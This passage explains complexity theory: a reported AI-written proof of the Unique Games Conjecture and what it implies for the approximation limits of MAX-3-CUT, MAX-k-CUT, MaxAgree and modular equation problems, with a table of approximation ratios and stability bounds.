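On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) states the theorem in terms of 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, a polynomial-time procedure turns every 3SAT formula into a Unique Games instance. If the formula has a solution, some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the instance's constraints; otherwise, no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ.

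OpenAI's proof and the reduction to MAX-k-CUT both encode labels as large tables. In the reduction, the table for a label records whom the corresponding dictator elects on each of the k^R lists. Computer scientists call this encoding the long code. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who describes the encoding in OpenAI's proof as "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. According to Xie, the noise in this construction rarely changes the result of decoding a correct table. The proof doesn't use Majority is Stablest, so combining the two theorems isn't circular.

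Heilman's result that no polynomial-time algorithm for MAX-3-CUT has an approximation ratio above 0.8360 now assumes only P ≠ NP. By late October, Heilman had already dropped the Unique Games Conjecture as an assumption in a hardness result for a clustering problem connected with the propeller conjecture. Dropping it also strengthens results on many other problems. For example, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*, point out that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture leaves P ≠ NP as the only assumption behind their theorem.

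These limits apply only to polynomial-time algorithms. The new theorem is consistent with Arora, Barak and Steurer's earlier algorithm for Unique Games, which takes less than exponential time. Xie explains that the exponent in the size of the constructed instance grows like a tower of exponentials as the permitted error shrinks, so even a fast algorithm for Unique Games would be very slow on instances that come from 3SAT.

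According to Moshkovitz, OpenAI's release also contains direct proofs of optimal hardness, without using Unique Games, for Max-Cut and for all constraint satisfaction problems, a class that includes MAX-k-CUT. Plurality is Stablest is still needed alongside such general theorems. In 2008 Raghavendra showed, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, that every problem in this class has a sharp limit on the ratio that efficient algorithms can achieve. Heilman notes that this theorem does not identify the limit for any particular problem. The limit for MAX-3-CUT came from the theorem about three sectors.

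### Four or more groups

For k ≥ 4, the Frieze–Jerrum algorithm would be the best possible if Plurality is Stablest held at the single correlation −1/(k − 1). Nobody has proved this for any k ≥ 4, but Borell's inequality shows that any improvement on the algorithm would be small. The last column of the table comes from applying the inequality to each group separately.

| Groups | Random assignment | Frieze–Jerrum algorithm | Limit from Borell's inequality alone |
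|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.8786 | 0.8786 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.8360 | 0.860 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.9906 | 0.9907 |

If P ≠ NP, the best ratio an efficient algorithm can achieve with four groups is between 0.857 and 0.875. García-Soriano and Miyauchi have calculated the algorithm's own ratio to within a millionth for up to 16 groups.

As k grows, the algorithm's ratio follows the formula

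1 − 1/k + 2 ln k/k²,

where the relative error in the last term tends to zero. Frieze and Jerrum found this formula, and Khot and colleagues showed, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, that no efficient algorithm does better to this order.

The last term comes from the slope of plurality's noise stability at ρ = 0, which is M²/(k − 1), where M is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables. For large k, M² is close to 2 ln k, so moving from ρ = 0 to ρ = −1/(k − 1) lowers the noise stability from 1/k to about 1/k − 2 ln k/k². Half-spaces of measure 1/k give the same two terms. The approximation is poor for moderate k. At k = 10, the formula gives 0.946, while the true ratio is 0.927.

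### When the number of groups is free

MaxAgree is a clustering problem that allows any number of groups of any size. Each edge of a graph is labeled positive or negative, and the goal is to divide the graph so that as many positive edges as possible stay inside groups and as many negative edges as possible are cut. García-Soriano and Miyauchi give an algorithm with ratio 0.7818, which rounds the vectors once with four random Gaussian directions and once with five, and keeps the better division. They also show that achieving a ratio above 0.802 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds.

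Their hardness proof uses points of Gaussian space as vertices, with negative edges between independent points and positive edges between points with correlation 3/4. A sharp analysis would require the most stable partition for every list of measures. Nobody knows all of these partitions, so they apply Borell's inequality to each group separately and acknowledge that this loses precision.

### Equations modulo 3

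The conjecture matters for MAX-3-CUT only at a negative correlation. Positive correlations matter for MAX-2-LIN(3), where the goal is to choose values that satisfy as many equations of the form x_i − x_j = c modulo 3 as possible. Random values satisfy a third of the equations on average. MAX-3-CUT is the same problem with the constraints x_i − x_j ≠ 0 instead.

The reduction is similar, but an equation is now satisfied when the two winners agree. Dictators satisfy a share (1 + 2ρ)/3 of the equations, and low-influence balanced rules satisfy at most L(ρ) + ε if the conjecture holds at ρ. The reduction enforces balance by using a single unknown for each set of three lists that differ only by adding the same number to every vote, modulo 3. Adding one to every vote then adds one to the winner, so each candidate wins on exactly a third of all lists.

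Heilman's theorem allows positive correlations up to 2/5. At that value, dictators satisfy 60% of the equations and plurality satisfies 48.9%, so any ratio above 0.8157 is NP-hard to achieve. This appears to be the best limit known, but the method could give a lower one. Plurality's share divided by the dictators' share keeps falling until the correlation ρ is about 0.615, where it is about 0.796. Proving that plurality is the most stable rule for three candidates at that correlation would therefore lower the limit from 0.816 to 0.796.
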